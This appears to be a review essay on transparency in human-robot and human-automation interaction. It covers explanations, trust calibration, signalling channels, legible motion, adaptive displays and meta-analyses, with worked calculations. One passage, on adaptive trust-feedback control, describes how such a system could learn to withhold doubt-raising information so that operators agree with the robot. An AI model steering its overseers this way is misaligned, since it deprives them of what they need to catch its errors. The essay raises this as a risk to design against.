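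On the first two maps, people who knew the rule pressed more keys in the game and lost less often, which suggests that they spent less time watching the robot. This advantage was gone by the third map, presumably because everyone had learned how the robot behaved. The evidence for this pattern is modest, since the overall statistical tests were significant but the comparisons on individual maps were not. The explanation did not significantly change how quickly people reported errors, so paying more attention to the game does not seem to have made them worse at monitoring the robot.

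Knowing the rule did not raise ratings of trust, but it did affect how people judged the errors. Those who knew the rule rated the robot as malfunctioning significantly more after an error than after a clean run, while the ratings of those who didn't know it fell in between. Operators need explanations like this, which give them grounds to fault the robot when it breaks the rule. The rule helped less with detecting errors than it might in practice, because the experimenters had told everyone which squares to watch.

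Participants' decisions are a better test of transparency than their ratings. *Transparency in HRI* (Nesset, Robb and colleagues, 2021) studied a robot that assessed suspected Covid-19 patients as they arrived at a hospital. The robot's errors lowered trust by an amount that depended on how transparent the interaction was. With high transparency, participants also made better-informed decisions about their health. Better-informed patients can still follow a wrong instruction, so the next step would be to count how often people rejected the robot's mistakes.

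Researchers can also test whether people understand what went wrong. *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports a study that tested explanations for robot faults using videos of a simulated inspection robot at a gas station. Viewers had to identify the cause of each failure and rate their confidence in their answer. Some wordings gave them misplaced confidence. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown this, because someone who is confidently wrong about a fault may trust the robot as much as someone who understands the fault.

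### Preserving trust and calibrating it

Kox and colleagues describe transparency as a major contributor to effective trust calibration, but their own experiment shows that trust can stay stable without being calibrated. The robot gave the same explanation before the successful crossing as it did before the quicksand. Just before the outcome, people who had heard it trusted the robot about equally in both cases, because nothing they had heard or seen distinguished a good detour from a bad one. The explanation protected trust whether the robot was right or wrong about the river. Trust came to match performance only when participants learned the outcome, after the bad detour had already caused the mission to fail.

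An explanation helps an operator judge whether a decision is good only if the robot would be less likely to give that explanation after a bad decision. Even a faithful explanation can fail this test. For example, a robot that is wrong about a river may faithfully explain a bad decision by giving the same reason it would give if it were right.

The explanation still had some value in the failed mission. A participant who heard it could conclude that the robot was bad at judging rivers and still trust it in a forest. A participant whose robot turned without explaining why knew only that it had wandered off and failed. Lee and See would call the first participant's trust more specific, and a general trust questionnaire would not detect the difference.

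Preserving trust can also be worthwhile on its own when the robot deserves it. Suppose 90% of a robot's detours are justified. Without an explanation, operators call it back from half of its good detours and half of its bad ones. With an explanation, they call it back from a tenth of each. Over 100 detours, the explanation saves 36 good ones from interruption and lets four more bad ones continue. That is a gain unless a bad detour does more than nine times as much harm as interrupting a good one. If only 60% of the detours are justified, the threshold drops to one and a half times, and a bad detour near quicksand would easily exceed it. Webb and Hunt accordingly aim for enough trust to do the task at hand, which can mean lowering an operator's trust when the robot is becoming a poor match for the job, or giving the operator more control.

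An experiment on calibration would have to let people act on their judgment. The robot would leave its route, sometimes for a good reason and sometimes because of a mistake, and participants could let it continue or call it back. Its explanation would have to include something they could check, such as a photograph of the riverbed that showed dry gravel in one case and wet sand in the other. The results might look like this:

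| Condition | Good detours allowed | Bad detours allowed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Explanation that only preserves trust | 85% | 70% | 0.51 | −0.78 |
| Explanation that helps people discriminate | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | −0.26 |

The two explanations would look equally successful to a researcher who tested only good detours, as Webb and colleagues did with refusals.

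Such an experiment would need many participants, because a detour surprises people less the second time. If each person saw only one detour, about 40 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 70% in the share of bad detours allowed, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting the fall from 40% to 30% would take about 350 per group. Researchers could use fewer people by giving each one a long series of missions in which the robot mostly kept to its route.

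## Channel, amount and timing

Designers have to decide which channel each of a robot's messages uses, how much it contains and when it arrives, because the people around the robot differ in what they can take in. A photograph of a riverbed helps an operator judge a detour only if she has a screen and time to look at it. A paramedic carrying a stretcher behind the robot can listen but can't read, and a passer-by may notice only which way the robot is moving.

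### Movement, lights, paths, screens and speech

| Channel | Conveys well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Which of a few places the robot is heading for | Gives no reasons, and little of anything when the robot stands still |
| Lights | Simple states, such as "working" or "fault" | One color may have several meanings |
| Projected or augmented-reality path | Exactly where the robot plans to go | Sunlight and obstacles spoil projections; augmented reality needs a headset or other device |
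| Screen | Reasons, figures and maps that people can reread | People have to look away from the robot |
| Speech | Short messages to people whose eyes are busy | Noise, language differences and long lists of figures |

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several of these channels on one robot. They showed 210 people online videos of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in situations such as meeting a pedestrian at a crosswalk. After each clip, viewers chose which of six actions they thought the robot would take next. With no signal, they were correct about 14% of the time. Body movements, such as leaning towards a turn, raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Combining channels that agreed with each other did not improve accuracy over text or speech alone.

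The test made text and speech easy to interpret. The robot's display might read "TURNING LEFT", and "Turn Left" was one of the answers. The researchers had also enlarged the display in the videos, but a pedestrian across the street might be unable to read it at its actual size.

Viewers' confidence was poorly calibrated. Those who saw no signal were nearly always wrong but rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, while those who saw body movements were right three times as often but rated theirs at about 4.2. People apparently don't realize how little they can infer from a robot that gives no signal, and an ambiguous signal may at least make them careful. Contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the body twisted left, reduced trust only slightly. This is worrying because a contradiction is good evidence that something is wrong with the robot.

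Videos also make signals seem clearer than they are in person. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested the same five messages on 100 people online and 139 visitors to a museum in Munich. A wheeled robot signaled either with a strip of LEDs or through a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which spoke, pointed and turned its head. People understood the humanoid's messages better than the LEDs, especially when the robot announced a turn. Overall, people understood the robot less well in the museum than online, and the drop was largest for the LEDs.

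The lights did better with simple states such as a fault, but flashing red was also used when something was blocking the robot's way. A visitor could see there was a problem without knowing whether to call a technician or move a box. Schreiter and colleagues recommend lights for the robot's status and a combination of channels for its intentions. Their main comparison can't show whether the pointing and head movements were necessary, because speech accompanied them in most of the messages.

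*Mirror Skin* (2025) notes that speech can be ambiguous and that noise, including the robot's own, can drown it out. A robot can instead project its path onto the floor, but bright light washes the image out and people or furniture can block it. Augmented reality, which Pokam Meguia and colleagues used to overlay graphics on a driver's view of the road, avoids some of these problems.

*Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a system that draws two paths for a mobile robot. A line of green cubes marks the overall route, which the robot calculates once from the obstacles on its map. Blue cubes mark the next stretch, which the robot recalculates continuously as it detects new obstacles. Where the two lines separate, an operator can see that the robot is about to take a detour, but not why. For a robot arm, the system shows a semi-transparent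 copy of the arm in its final position, then removes it to avoid clutter.

Clutter is a problem with such displays. *ReachVox* (2025) tested a virtual-reality display that fills the space around a robot arm with small blocks to show what the arm can reach. Six participants found it made their task easier and faster, but two found it confusing at first, and one had to move the robot out of the way to see the display.

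### Motion that reveals a goal

A robot that has to move anyway can choose a path that makes its goal obvious, without needing a screen, headset or shared language. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legibility from predictability, which engineers had tended to treat as one property. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. The two can conflict because the path people expect may point towards several goals.

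Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics. They assume that an observer expects the robot to move efficiently, and that "cost" measures inefficiency, for example by the length of the path. After seeing part of the path, the observer judges each possible goal G as follows:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−cost so far − cheapest remaining cost to G) / exp(−cheapest total cost to G)

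P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The fraction compares the best trip to G that includes the observed path with the best trip to G from the start. It is 1 if the robot has made no detour on the way to G, and it gets smaller the further the path strays from an efficient route. Dividing each goal's result by the sum over all the goals turns it into a probability.

Suppose a delivery robot starts in the middle of a hospital lobby, 10 meters from the far wall. The wall has two doors, one 3 meters to the left of straight ahead and one 3 meters to the right. The robot is going to the right-hand door, but a nurse thinks the two doors are equally likely. Routes are compared by length, and the shortest route to either door is 10.44 meters.

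If the robot drives straight at the right-hand door, then after 5 meters it is 5.44 meters from that door and 6.84 meters from the left-hand one. The right-hand door's fraction is exp(−10.44)/exp(−10.44), which is 1, and the left-hand door's is exp(−11.84)/exp(−10.44), which is about 0.25. The nurse should therefore be 1/1.25, or 80%, sure that the robot is going right.

Suppose the robot heads for a point 3 meters to the right and 4 meters ahead, then drives straight forward to the door. (A real robot would round the corner into a curve.) After 5 meters, it is 6 meters from the right-hand door and 8.49 meters from the left-hand door. The right-hand door's fraction falls to exp(−11)/exp(−10.44), or 0.57, because this route is slightly longer than the direct one. The left-hand door's fraction falls much further, to exp(−13.49)/exp(−10.44), or 0.05. The nurse should now be 92% sure that the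 robot is going to the right-hand door.

| Distance traveled | Shortest path: chance of right-hand door | Exaggerated path: chance of right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 63% | 74% |
| 5 m | 80% | 92% |
| 7.5 m | 95% | 97% |

The exaggerated path is 11 meters long, about 5% longer than the shortest one. On the shortest path, the nurse would be 92% sure of the robot's destination only after it had gone 6.9 meters. If the medicine belongs behind the left-hand door, the exaggerated path lets her stop the robot nearly 2 meters sooner. Legible motion can therefore help people overrule a robot as well as follow it, if they know where it should be going.

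Dragan and Srinivasa tested legibility by asking people to stop a video as soon as they knew which of two objects a hand or moving dot was heading for. Exaggerated paths averaged 6.75 and direct paths 5.73 on a score combining speed and correctness. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. The difference between the two kinds of path was statistically significant but small.

A separate group rated how well each path matched what they expected. The direct path matched better for a human hand and a simple moving dot, as the theory predicts, but not for a two-armed robot called HERB. The researchers asked five more people what path they expected from HERB, and each described a different one. One thought HERB's hand was too big and would knock over the other object. The formula works only if the robot's model of what its observer considers efficient is correct, and observers may disagree. *From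 Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) adds that the right path also depends on what information the observer has.

Too much exaggeration can also make the goal less clear. In a test with 297 people and seven paths for the dot, legibility rose with moderate exaggeration and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. An extreme curve looks like an unexplained detour. Exaggeration does not help with the middle one of three goals, because a curve to either side would suggest one of the others.

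The curve of a robot's path doesn't show why the robot chose its goal or how reliable its sensors are. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes a way for motion to show confidence in one special case, where a person and a robot steer together and the robot has to guess what the person wants. The robot shows its guess by the direction it moves and its confidence by how much control it takes over.

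### More information and more work

A robot that writes or speaks can give the operator far more information than one that only moves, which can be too much. Extra words can still reduce workload if they save the operator from guessing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, contrast a robot that tells a driver the cause of something unusual on the road with one whose long explanations or busy animations take effort to process.

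As a rough test, a message is worth sending if it saves the operator more time than it takes to read. Suppose the robot over the earthquake valley explains every change of course, and each explanation takes four seconds to read. Without explanations, the operator checks the video for 30 seconds whenever a change surprises her. If one change in ten surprises her, the explanations save an average of three seconds of checking per change, which is less than the time they take to read. If one in four does, they save seven and a half seconds. Explaining only the surprising changes would be better in both cases, but the robot would have to predict which ones they were. The calculation also counts checking only as lost time, although it may be how she discovers a mistake.

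Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, tested the amount of information directly. Each of 72 people worked online with a simulated robot, and had ten minutes to find eight victims and bring them back in a set order. There were four versions of the robot:

- The silent robot wrote only when it needed help.
- The "transparent" robot also reported what it was doing and what it had found. (Verhagen and colleagues use the word more narrowly than most researchers, to mean conveying "what" but not "why".)
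- The explaining robot added a reason to each report.
- The adaptive robot gave most reasons only once, and sent only the most important messages when less than five minutes remained.

Each person worked with one version at two levels of interdependence. At the low level, the person and the robot had four victims each and hardly needed each other. At the high level, they shared all eight, and the robot couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, so it had to ask for help. The researchers paused each task twice to ask the person what the robot had done, where it was and what it had found.

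| Robot | Workload (0–100), low and high interdependence | Situation awareness (questions right), low and high interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 39 and 45 | 18% and 56% |
| Transparent | 35 and 39 | 42% and 59% |
| Explaining | 30 and 37 | 47% and 71% |
| Adaptive | 34 and 37 | 44% and 69% |

The extra messages did not measurably increase workload. People with the silent robot reported the highest average workload, perhaps because they had to guess more, but the differences between the robots could be due to chance. High interdependence raised workload and lowered trust and team performance.

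At low interdependence, people with the silent robot answered 18% of the questions correctly, which is no better than guessing, since most questions had five options. People with any of the three talkative robots did significantly better. At high interdependence, people with the silent robot answered 56% correctly, and only those with the explaining robot did significantly better. People may already have been watching the robot more closely because they needed it, but the questions also partly differed between the two levels, so the rise from 18% to 56% isn't purely due to attention.

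People trusted all three talkative robots more than the silent one, but adding reasons did not significantly increase trust further. The robot's style also had no significant effect on team performance. Better situation awareness was associated with better performance, by about 2.7 percentage points for every ten points of awareness when interdependence was high. If better awareness caused the better performance, the explaining robot's 15-point advantage in awareness over the silent one would add about four points to performance. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in an experiment with 18 people per robot.

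People who received reasons were also more willing to let the robot rescue a victim they had found. They may have been coordinating better, or they may simply have been more willing to delegate. The robot asked for help with tasks it couldn't do instead of making mistakes at them, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons would have helped anyone catch an error.

### Letting operators choose

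If the right amount of information varies between decisions, operators could choose when to see more. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this with the Western Australian vehicle task in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. Each student completed 50 missions with a sparse display, 50 with a fuller one that showed the aid's calculations, and 50 in which they could choose between the two. The aid's recommendation was right 80% of the time. The researchers hoped that students would read the calculations more carefully if they had chosen to see them.

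In the first experiment, students looked over each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose a display. In the second, they began with the sparse display and could click to see the calculations at any time. They asked for the fuller display in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it caused no delay and added little clutter. Individuals varied widely; in the second experiment, 24% never asked for it and 14% always did.

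Students asked for more information when a mission looked difficult. In the first experiment, they rated mission difficulty at 5.5 out of 10 when they chose the fuller display, compared with 3.9 when they didn't. They didn't choose the fuller display significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

Having the choice did not improve accuracy over either fixed display in either experiment. In the first experiment, students accepted 91% of good advice when they could choose, compared with 88% with the sparse display and 92% with the fuller one. They were also more inclined to agree than with the sparse display, and they did not reject more of the bad advice. They reported a higher workload when they had to choose, but this did not happen again in the second experiment.

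This is partly because the fuller display helped less than usual, so there was less to gain from choosing it. When the researchers pooled these experiments with four earlier ones from their laboratory, the fuller display did improve sensitivity (d′) by raising the hit rate, but it did not raise the share of bad advice rejected.

A deeper problem may be that operators can't always tell when they need to check the aid's calculations. An operator can see that a mission is hard, but she can't see that the aid has overlooked a storm without looking at the calculations. If the aid makes that mistake on a mission that seems easy, she has no reason to ask for them. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest giving operators a measure of each mission's difficulty to help them choose. A sign that the aid itself might be wrong, such as low confidence, would be more directly relevant, although it wouldn't flag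 errors that the aid makes confidently.

### Letting a program choose

A program could instead make the choice based on the operator's behavior. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built one for a simulated search of buildings that might contain gunmen. It uses a POMDP, the framework Wang and Pynadath used to model a robot's uncertainty about buildings, but here the hidden variables are the operator's trust and workload, each of which can be low or high.

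For each building, the robot recommended light or heavy armor. At low transparency, it gave only its report and recommendation. At medium transparency, it added a bar showing how much danger its sensors detected. At high transparency, it also showed seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

The program has three inputs besides its own choice of transparency level: the current recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and how the operator responded. It takes agreement as a sign of high trust and a slow response as a sign of high workload. After each building, it updates its belief about the operator:

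new belief in state s′ ∝ P(response | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, situation) × old belief in s

The sum runs over the states s that she might have been in before and predicts her new state, given the recommendation, the previous result and the transparency level. The first term then corrects the prediction using her response. Akash and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 196 people recruited online, who each completed three missions of 15 buildings.

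Suppose the program predicts a 65% chance that an operator's trust is high, and she then rejects the robot's advice. In the fitted model, someone with high trust rejects advice 2.1% of the time and someone with low trust 99.7% of the time. The chance that her trust is high therefore falls to (0.65 × 0.021) / (0.65 × 0.021 + 0.35 × 0.997), or about 4%.

For each transparency level, the program multiplies the probability of each hidden state by the long-term value of using that level in that state, then adds the results. It uses the level with the highest total for the next building. The long-term value depends on two penalties, one for time lost through wrong decisions and one for time spent deciding. A designer sets the balance between them.

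Akash and colleagues tested three such balances on two further groups, of 100 and 97 people after exclusions. Among the fixed levels, high transparency led to the best but slowest decisions. The adaptive programs fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. A program that put 91% of the weight on correct decisions led to better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency. The adaptive programs therefore offered a choice of compromises between speed and accuracy, rather than improving both.

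Even that gain may not come from tracking the operator's state. A program that switched between low and high transparency at random would probably also produce results between those of the two fixed levels. Akash and colleagues compared their programs only with fixed levels, so their experiment can't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right moment and how much from mixing the levels.

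### Steering trust

The hidden state called "trust" is also questionable, because in the fitted model it is almost the same as agreeing with the robot. If a participant studies the thermal images, spots a gunman and correctly rejects the robot's advice, the model classifies her as having lost trust. If she takes her time, it also classifies her as overloaded.

Following the robot was a poor strategy. Light armor took 3 seconds per building, plus a 20-second delay if gunmen were inside, while heavy armor always took 7 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time and half the buildings held gunmen, so 30% of the buildings it reported as clear were dangerous. Wearing light armor in the buildings reported as clear therefore took 3 + 0.30 × 20 = 9 seconds on average. Always following the robot would take an average of 8 seconds per building, compared with 7 for ignoring it and always wearing heavy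 armor. An operator could beat both strategies only by working out which reports were wrong, and the thermal images were her best way to do that.

When the designers gave equal weight to correct decisions and quick ones, the program never showed the images, because they took too long to read. When the robot recommended heavy armor, the program chose displays to increase trust, which in some situations meant showing less information. Akash and colleagues had a defensible reason for this, since heavy armor is the safe choice and wearing it unnecessarily wastes only four seconds. Trust also matters in their program only as a way to save time. With more weight on correct decisions, the program showed the images to people who seemed very trusting.

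But the same system would work just as well if a manufacturer rewarded it for getting operators to agree with the robot. It would learn to withhold information that makes people doubt the robot, and every message it did show could still be true. An operator would have no way of knowing that it was showing her less because she had begun to disagree.

Designers can limit this risk by keeping some information available to the operator at all times. In the building search, the operator could always open the thermal images with one click, and the program could decide only whether to open them automatically. It could also base that decision on how likely the recommendation is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. The images would then open for a doubtful "light armor" recommendation whether or not the operator trusted the robot.

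## Results across studies and with working professionals

Many experiments on transparency had only 20 to 40 people in each group, so a single result could be due to chance or to the particular display. Reviewers have therefore looked for patterns across experiments. For a 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and early 2021 and kept 17 experiments. Each compared more transparency with less in a safety-critical setting and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. About half were military, and twelve tested students or other people with no expertise in the job. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

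The benefits depended on what the operator had to do.

| Operator's role | Experiments | Performance with more transparency | Workload with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the machine's proposals | 6 | Usually more accurate decisions, but no consistent change in speed | No change |
| Supervise the machine and step in | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly lower |
| Only monitor the machine | 6 | Hardly measured | Mixed |

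The last row is weak evidence on whether transparency improves decisions, because the participants had no decisions to make. Some of them did understand the machine better when it showed more information.

Only two of the 17 experiments found higher workload. In one, people looked at the fuller display for longer, which may just mean that they were reading it. In the other, Guznov and colleagues' study of a ground robot that sent text messages, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, probably because people had more text to read.

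For proposals, the review reports that transparency helped people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice in three experiments. But its detailed account mentions rejections separately for only one of them, and describes the other two as improving overall accuracy. Accuracy can rise without people catching more errors, as it did in the Western Australian vehicle experiments.

Van de Merwe and colleagues found the statistical reporting too uneven to calculate an average effect, so they compared which experiments had found an effect. This method can miss real benefits. If transparency improves performance by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 20 people in each of two groups has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching statistical significance. Six such experiments would produce about two positive results, and a reader who counted the positive results would think that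 transparency usually fails.

### Two attempts to calculate an average

Pooling the numbers avoids this problem. Sargent, Walters and Wickens did so in 2023, and so did Rajabiyazdi in her doctoral research, but they reached different conclusions.

Both used effect sizes, which express the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Sargent and colleagues drew on 81 studies and found benefits on most measures. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) gives their figures for introducing or increasing transparency.

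| Outcome | Overall | Routine operation | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

In routine operation, the average person with more transparency made fewer errors than about 85% of people with less. When the automation failed, that figure fell to about 67%, so the benefit, measured in standard deviations, was less than half as large.

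Transparency made people depend on the automation more, and the increase was largest when the automation failed. Depending on a failing machine is misuse and should produce more errors, yet errors fell. The most likely explanation is that the figures for dependence and errors come from different sets of studies. If each overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for routine operation and failure, routine operation has about 95% of the weight for errors but only 67% for dependence. The impressive overall figure for errors therefore comes almost entirely from machines that were working normally.

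Rajabiyazdi used narrower rules in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, accepting only randomized experiments that disclosed information about the automation in an uncertain situation where people had something to lose. She found 46, of which 30 measured task performance. For one analysis she pooled ten that compared a display with the same display plus a single type of information. She reports that these ten don't support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average.

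The two syntheses conflict less than they seem to. Sargent and colleagues counted any increase in transparency, so a display that added several kinds of information at once could qualify, and the combination may help even when a single item doesn't. Ten studies also leave a wide margin of error, so failing to establish a benefit doesn't mean there is none.

The effects probably also vary between displays. Suppose the average benefit is 0.3, the true effects of different displays have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each experiment measures its own display's effect with a standard error of 0.3. A reviewer who pooled ten typical experiments would get a 95% confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.66, which includes zero, and would not report a benefit. A reviewer who pooled 81 would get an interval of about 0.17 to 0.43 and would report one, although both sampled the same population of displays.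 However many studies they pooled, about 27% of new displays would make performance worse.

Rajabiyazdi concluded that there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". In her own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students used a machine-learning aid to judge whether hydraulic components needed replacing. She found no evidence that showing the aid's rationale improved their reliance decisions, trust, performance or workload.

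Her pooled result is also provisional, because she had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or checked for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results more readily than null ones. Some experiments also reported too little data for her to use.

### Nuclear operators

Because professionals know the equipment, they might need transparency less than students do, or they might use it better. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

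The first two studies concerned automation that controls individual components, such as the interlocks that stop equipment from operating in unsafe conditions. The transparent version displayed automatic activity next to the components, provided detailed views of the controllers, and gave visual and spoken messages about what the automation was doing. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews with this version responded faster to upsets, noticed more deviations in the plant, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex.

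In the first experiment, the feedback identified the failed equipment but not the cause, and operators did not rate their situation awareness any higher. In the second, they rated it higher when the spoken feedback included the cause.

In the third experiment, automation carried out procedures across the whole plant by itself during a cold start-up. Two additional displays showed which step the automation was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. The displays did not measurably improve awareness, workload or goal achievement. Crews with the displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of the system information.

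The airline pilots who skipped weather broadcasts also checked less, but their program never gave bad advice. The nuclear crews missed things they should have noticed. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators couldn't watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Rajabiyazdi summarizes the result as the worst performance combined with calibrated trust. If that is right, a researcher who measured only trust would have approved the displays.

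Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending transparency to agent-like automation. But their experiments can't isolate the effect of the type of automation, because the location of the information also changed. In the first two experiments, much of the information was beside the component it described, and in the third it was on separate screens. Showing the plant-wide automation's activity beside the pumps and valves it was operating would help separate the two effects.

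### Ship navigators and army pilots

Van de Merwe then tested transparency on a system that plans how a ship should avoid collisions and running aground. According to his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the work began with observations and interviews of 11 navigators, and five navigators helped develop the displays in workshops. DNV (2023), the Norwegian company where he worked, divided the information the system could show into the objects it has detected, the risks they pose, the actions it plans and those it is carrying out.

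For the main experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the system's displays in 16 traffic situations. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they revealed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. With more transparency, navigators had better situation awareness and reported no extra workload. Heavy traffic normally made the system harder to understand, but with transparency it no longer reduced navigators' comprehension of the system's reasoning.

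They also needed longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. A navigator with ten minutes before a possible collision has time for that, but one with 30 seconds may not.

Some of the gain in awareness is unsurprising, since people can answer questions about a system's reasoning more easily when that reasoning is on the screen. The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the result is evidence about how well they understood it, not about whether they would have overruled a dangerous maneuver.

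A recent study of military pilots had nearly the opposite result. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, gave 24 US Army aviators a computer test with four simultaneous tasks. A program estimated each aviator's workload and could take over part of the work. A display showed the automation's state and rationale in some sessions but not others. The aviators also either chose when to hand over a task or had the automation take it from them.

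With the transparent display, the aviators had a higher workload and were worse at monitoring the system, handling several tasks at once, understanding the situation and anticipating what would come next. Transparency did not significantly increase trust, but having a choice did. Aviators who had a choice also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching a task after handing it over. Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving the explanations off by default, letting pilots consent to each handover and showing more on demand.

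This study comes close to testing the messages Lyons proposes in the human state model, because the automation acted on an estimate of the person's condition. It suggests that asking permission helps more than explaining, at least when the pilot is busy. But the four tasks were only a substitute for flying, and an aviator may accept a handover in a test that she would refuse in a helicopter.

The results from professionals may differ because the benefit of transparency depends on how much attention they can spare. The navigators only had to understand the system, while the aviators had four jobs and the nuclear crews in the third experiment had to monitor a whole plant. This would also explain why information beside the components helped the crews, who were already looking there. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same professionals the same display at several levels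 of workload and counting how often they caught the machine's errors.

### Separating the type of information from the amount

The cumulative displays in the SAT experiments are typical of the field, because all 17 experiments in the 2022 review built up the display in steps. Each step changes the type of information on the screen and increases the amount, so researchers can't tell which change produced the result.

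Suppose an experiment finds a sensitivity (d′) of 1.0 with the recommendation alone, 1.5 with reasons, and 1.5 with reasons and forecasts. These results would be consistent with forecasts being useless, but also with forecasts helping only operators who aren't already reading the reasons.

| Display | d′ if forecasts are useless | d′ if forecasts help but the full display is too crowded |
|---|---|---|
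| Recommendation only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recommendation, reasons and forecasts | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recommendation and forecasts | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Only the fourth display distinguishes the accounts, and a cumulative experiment leaves it out. A designer relying on such an experiment would drop forecasts altogether, even though, if the second account is right, she could use one when she has room for only one short message and the reasons are too long to show.

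Testing every combination of reasons, forecasts and uncertainty takes eight displays instead of four. Irrelevant text could show whether reasons merely persuade. It could also test for crowding, because if crowding is the problem, adding irrelevant text that takes up as much space as the forecasts should make performance worse. Wang and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty in their simulated building searches by testing confidence and sensor readings separately.

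Pooling the studies doesn't remove the confound and can make it worse, because it averages over "level 3" displays that present different messages. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues judged it premature to treat the SAT model as validated, partly because its levels differed from one interface to the next.

### Trust ratings and calibration

Of the 46 experiments that Rajabiyazdi found eligible, 38 measured trust and 30 measured task performance. Trust ratings are easy to collect but a poor substitute for watching what people do. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which Patton and Wickens found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Changes in a machine's reliability also affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence.

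Experimenters can measure calibration from trust ratings only if they also vary how reliable the machine is. If transparency improves calibration, the gap in trust between a reliable machine and an unreliable one should usually be wider when the display is transparent. Short has reviewed the few experiments that varied both reliability and transparency. Hussein and colleagues compared aids that were 70% and 90% reliable, and Wright and colleagues compared 67% with 100%. Transparency did not change the effect of reliability on trust in either study. Kaltenbach and Dolgov reported that transparency amplified the effect in a coffee-manufacturing task, but their result is hard to interpret because they did not find that trust rose with reliability overall. An unpublished study by Short's group found that transparency instead weakened the effect of reliability on both trust and dependence.

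The building searches by Wang and colleagues showed that a narrower gap isn't always a bad sign, so experimenters need to record decisions as well as ratings.

In Short's two experiments, 208 and 163 people judged whether a school should close because of snow. An automated forecast was right 70% or 90% of the time, and half of the conditions also included the raw data behind it. In the first experiment, the forecast was sometimes wrong because weather is hard to predict, so the raw data supported it even then. In the second, it was wrong because the program had miscalculated, and the raw data could reveal the mistake. People trusted the forecasts highly with or without the data. There were only trends towards the data helping more when the forecast was less reliable.

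### Physical robots and long use

One of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review (6%) involved robotics. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of teams of people and AI, warns against treating robots as simply an extension of advisory software. Robots can lose their radio link, get stuck and have to pass control back to a person at awkward moments, and most simulations leave these problems out.

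People who use machines in dangerous places often base their trust on evidence that no display provides. *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* (2026) reports interviews with mine rescue workers about robots. One said, "I want to see the trials and make sure it was actually accurate." Another rejected any system that failed even 1% of the time. Both had reason to be cautious. At the Sago mine disaster in 2006, a rescue robot's tether tangled and the robot lost power within the first 40 feet. A year later, dust interfered with another robot's sensors at Crandall Canyon.

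Nearly every machine in the experiments would fail the second worker's standard, and perhaps most human rescuers would too. The first worker's demand is more useful to a designer, because records from trials in dust and darkness would help the worker decide where to send the robot. A live display could then mainly show what has changed since the trials, such as a snagged tether.

*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (2022) reports interviews with navigators aboard two ships with automatic docking. Some called the system "Betty". They admired how it docked in fog but complained that it nagged and did "weird things". They said they had moved into a backup role, and their accounts of working with the system didn't match those of its designers. A navigator in that role may go for months without needing to take over, and as the system becomes familiar, she could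 come to ignore an explanation that she read carefully in her first week.

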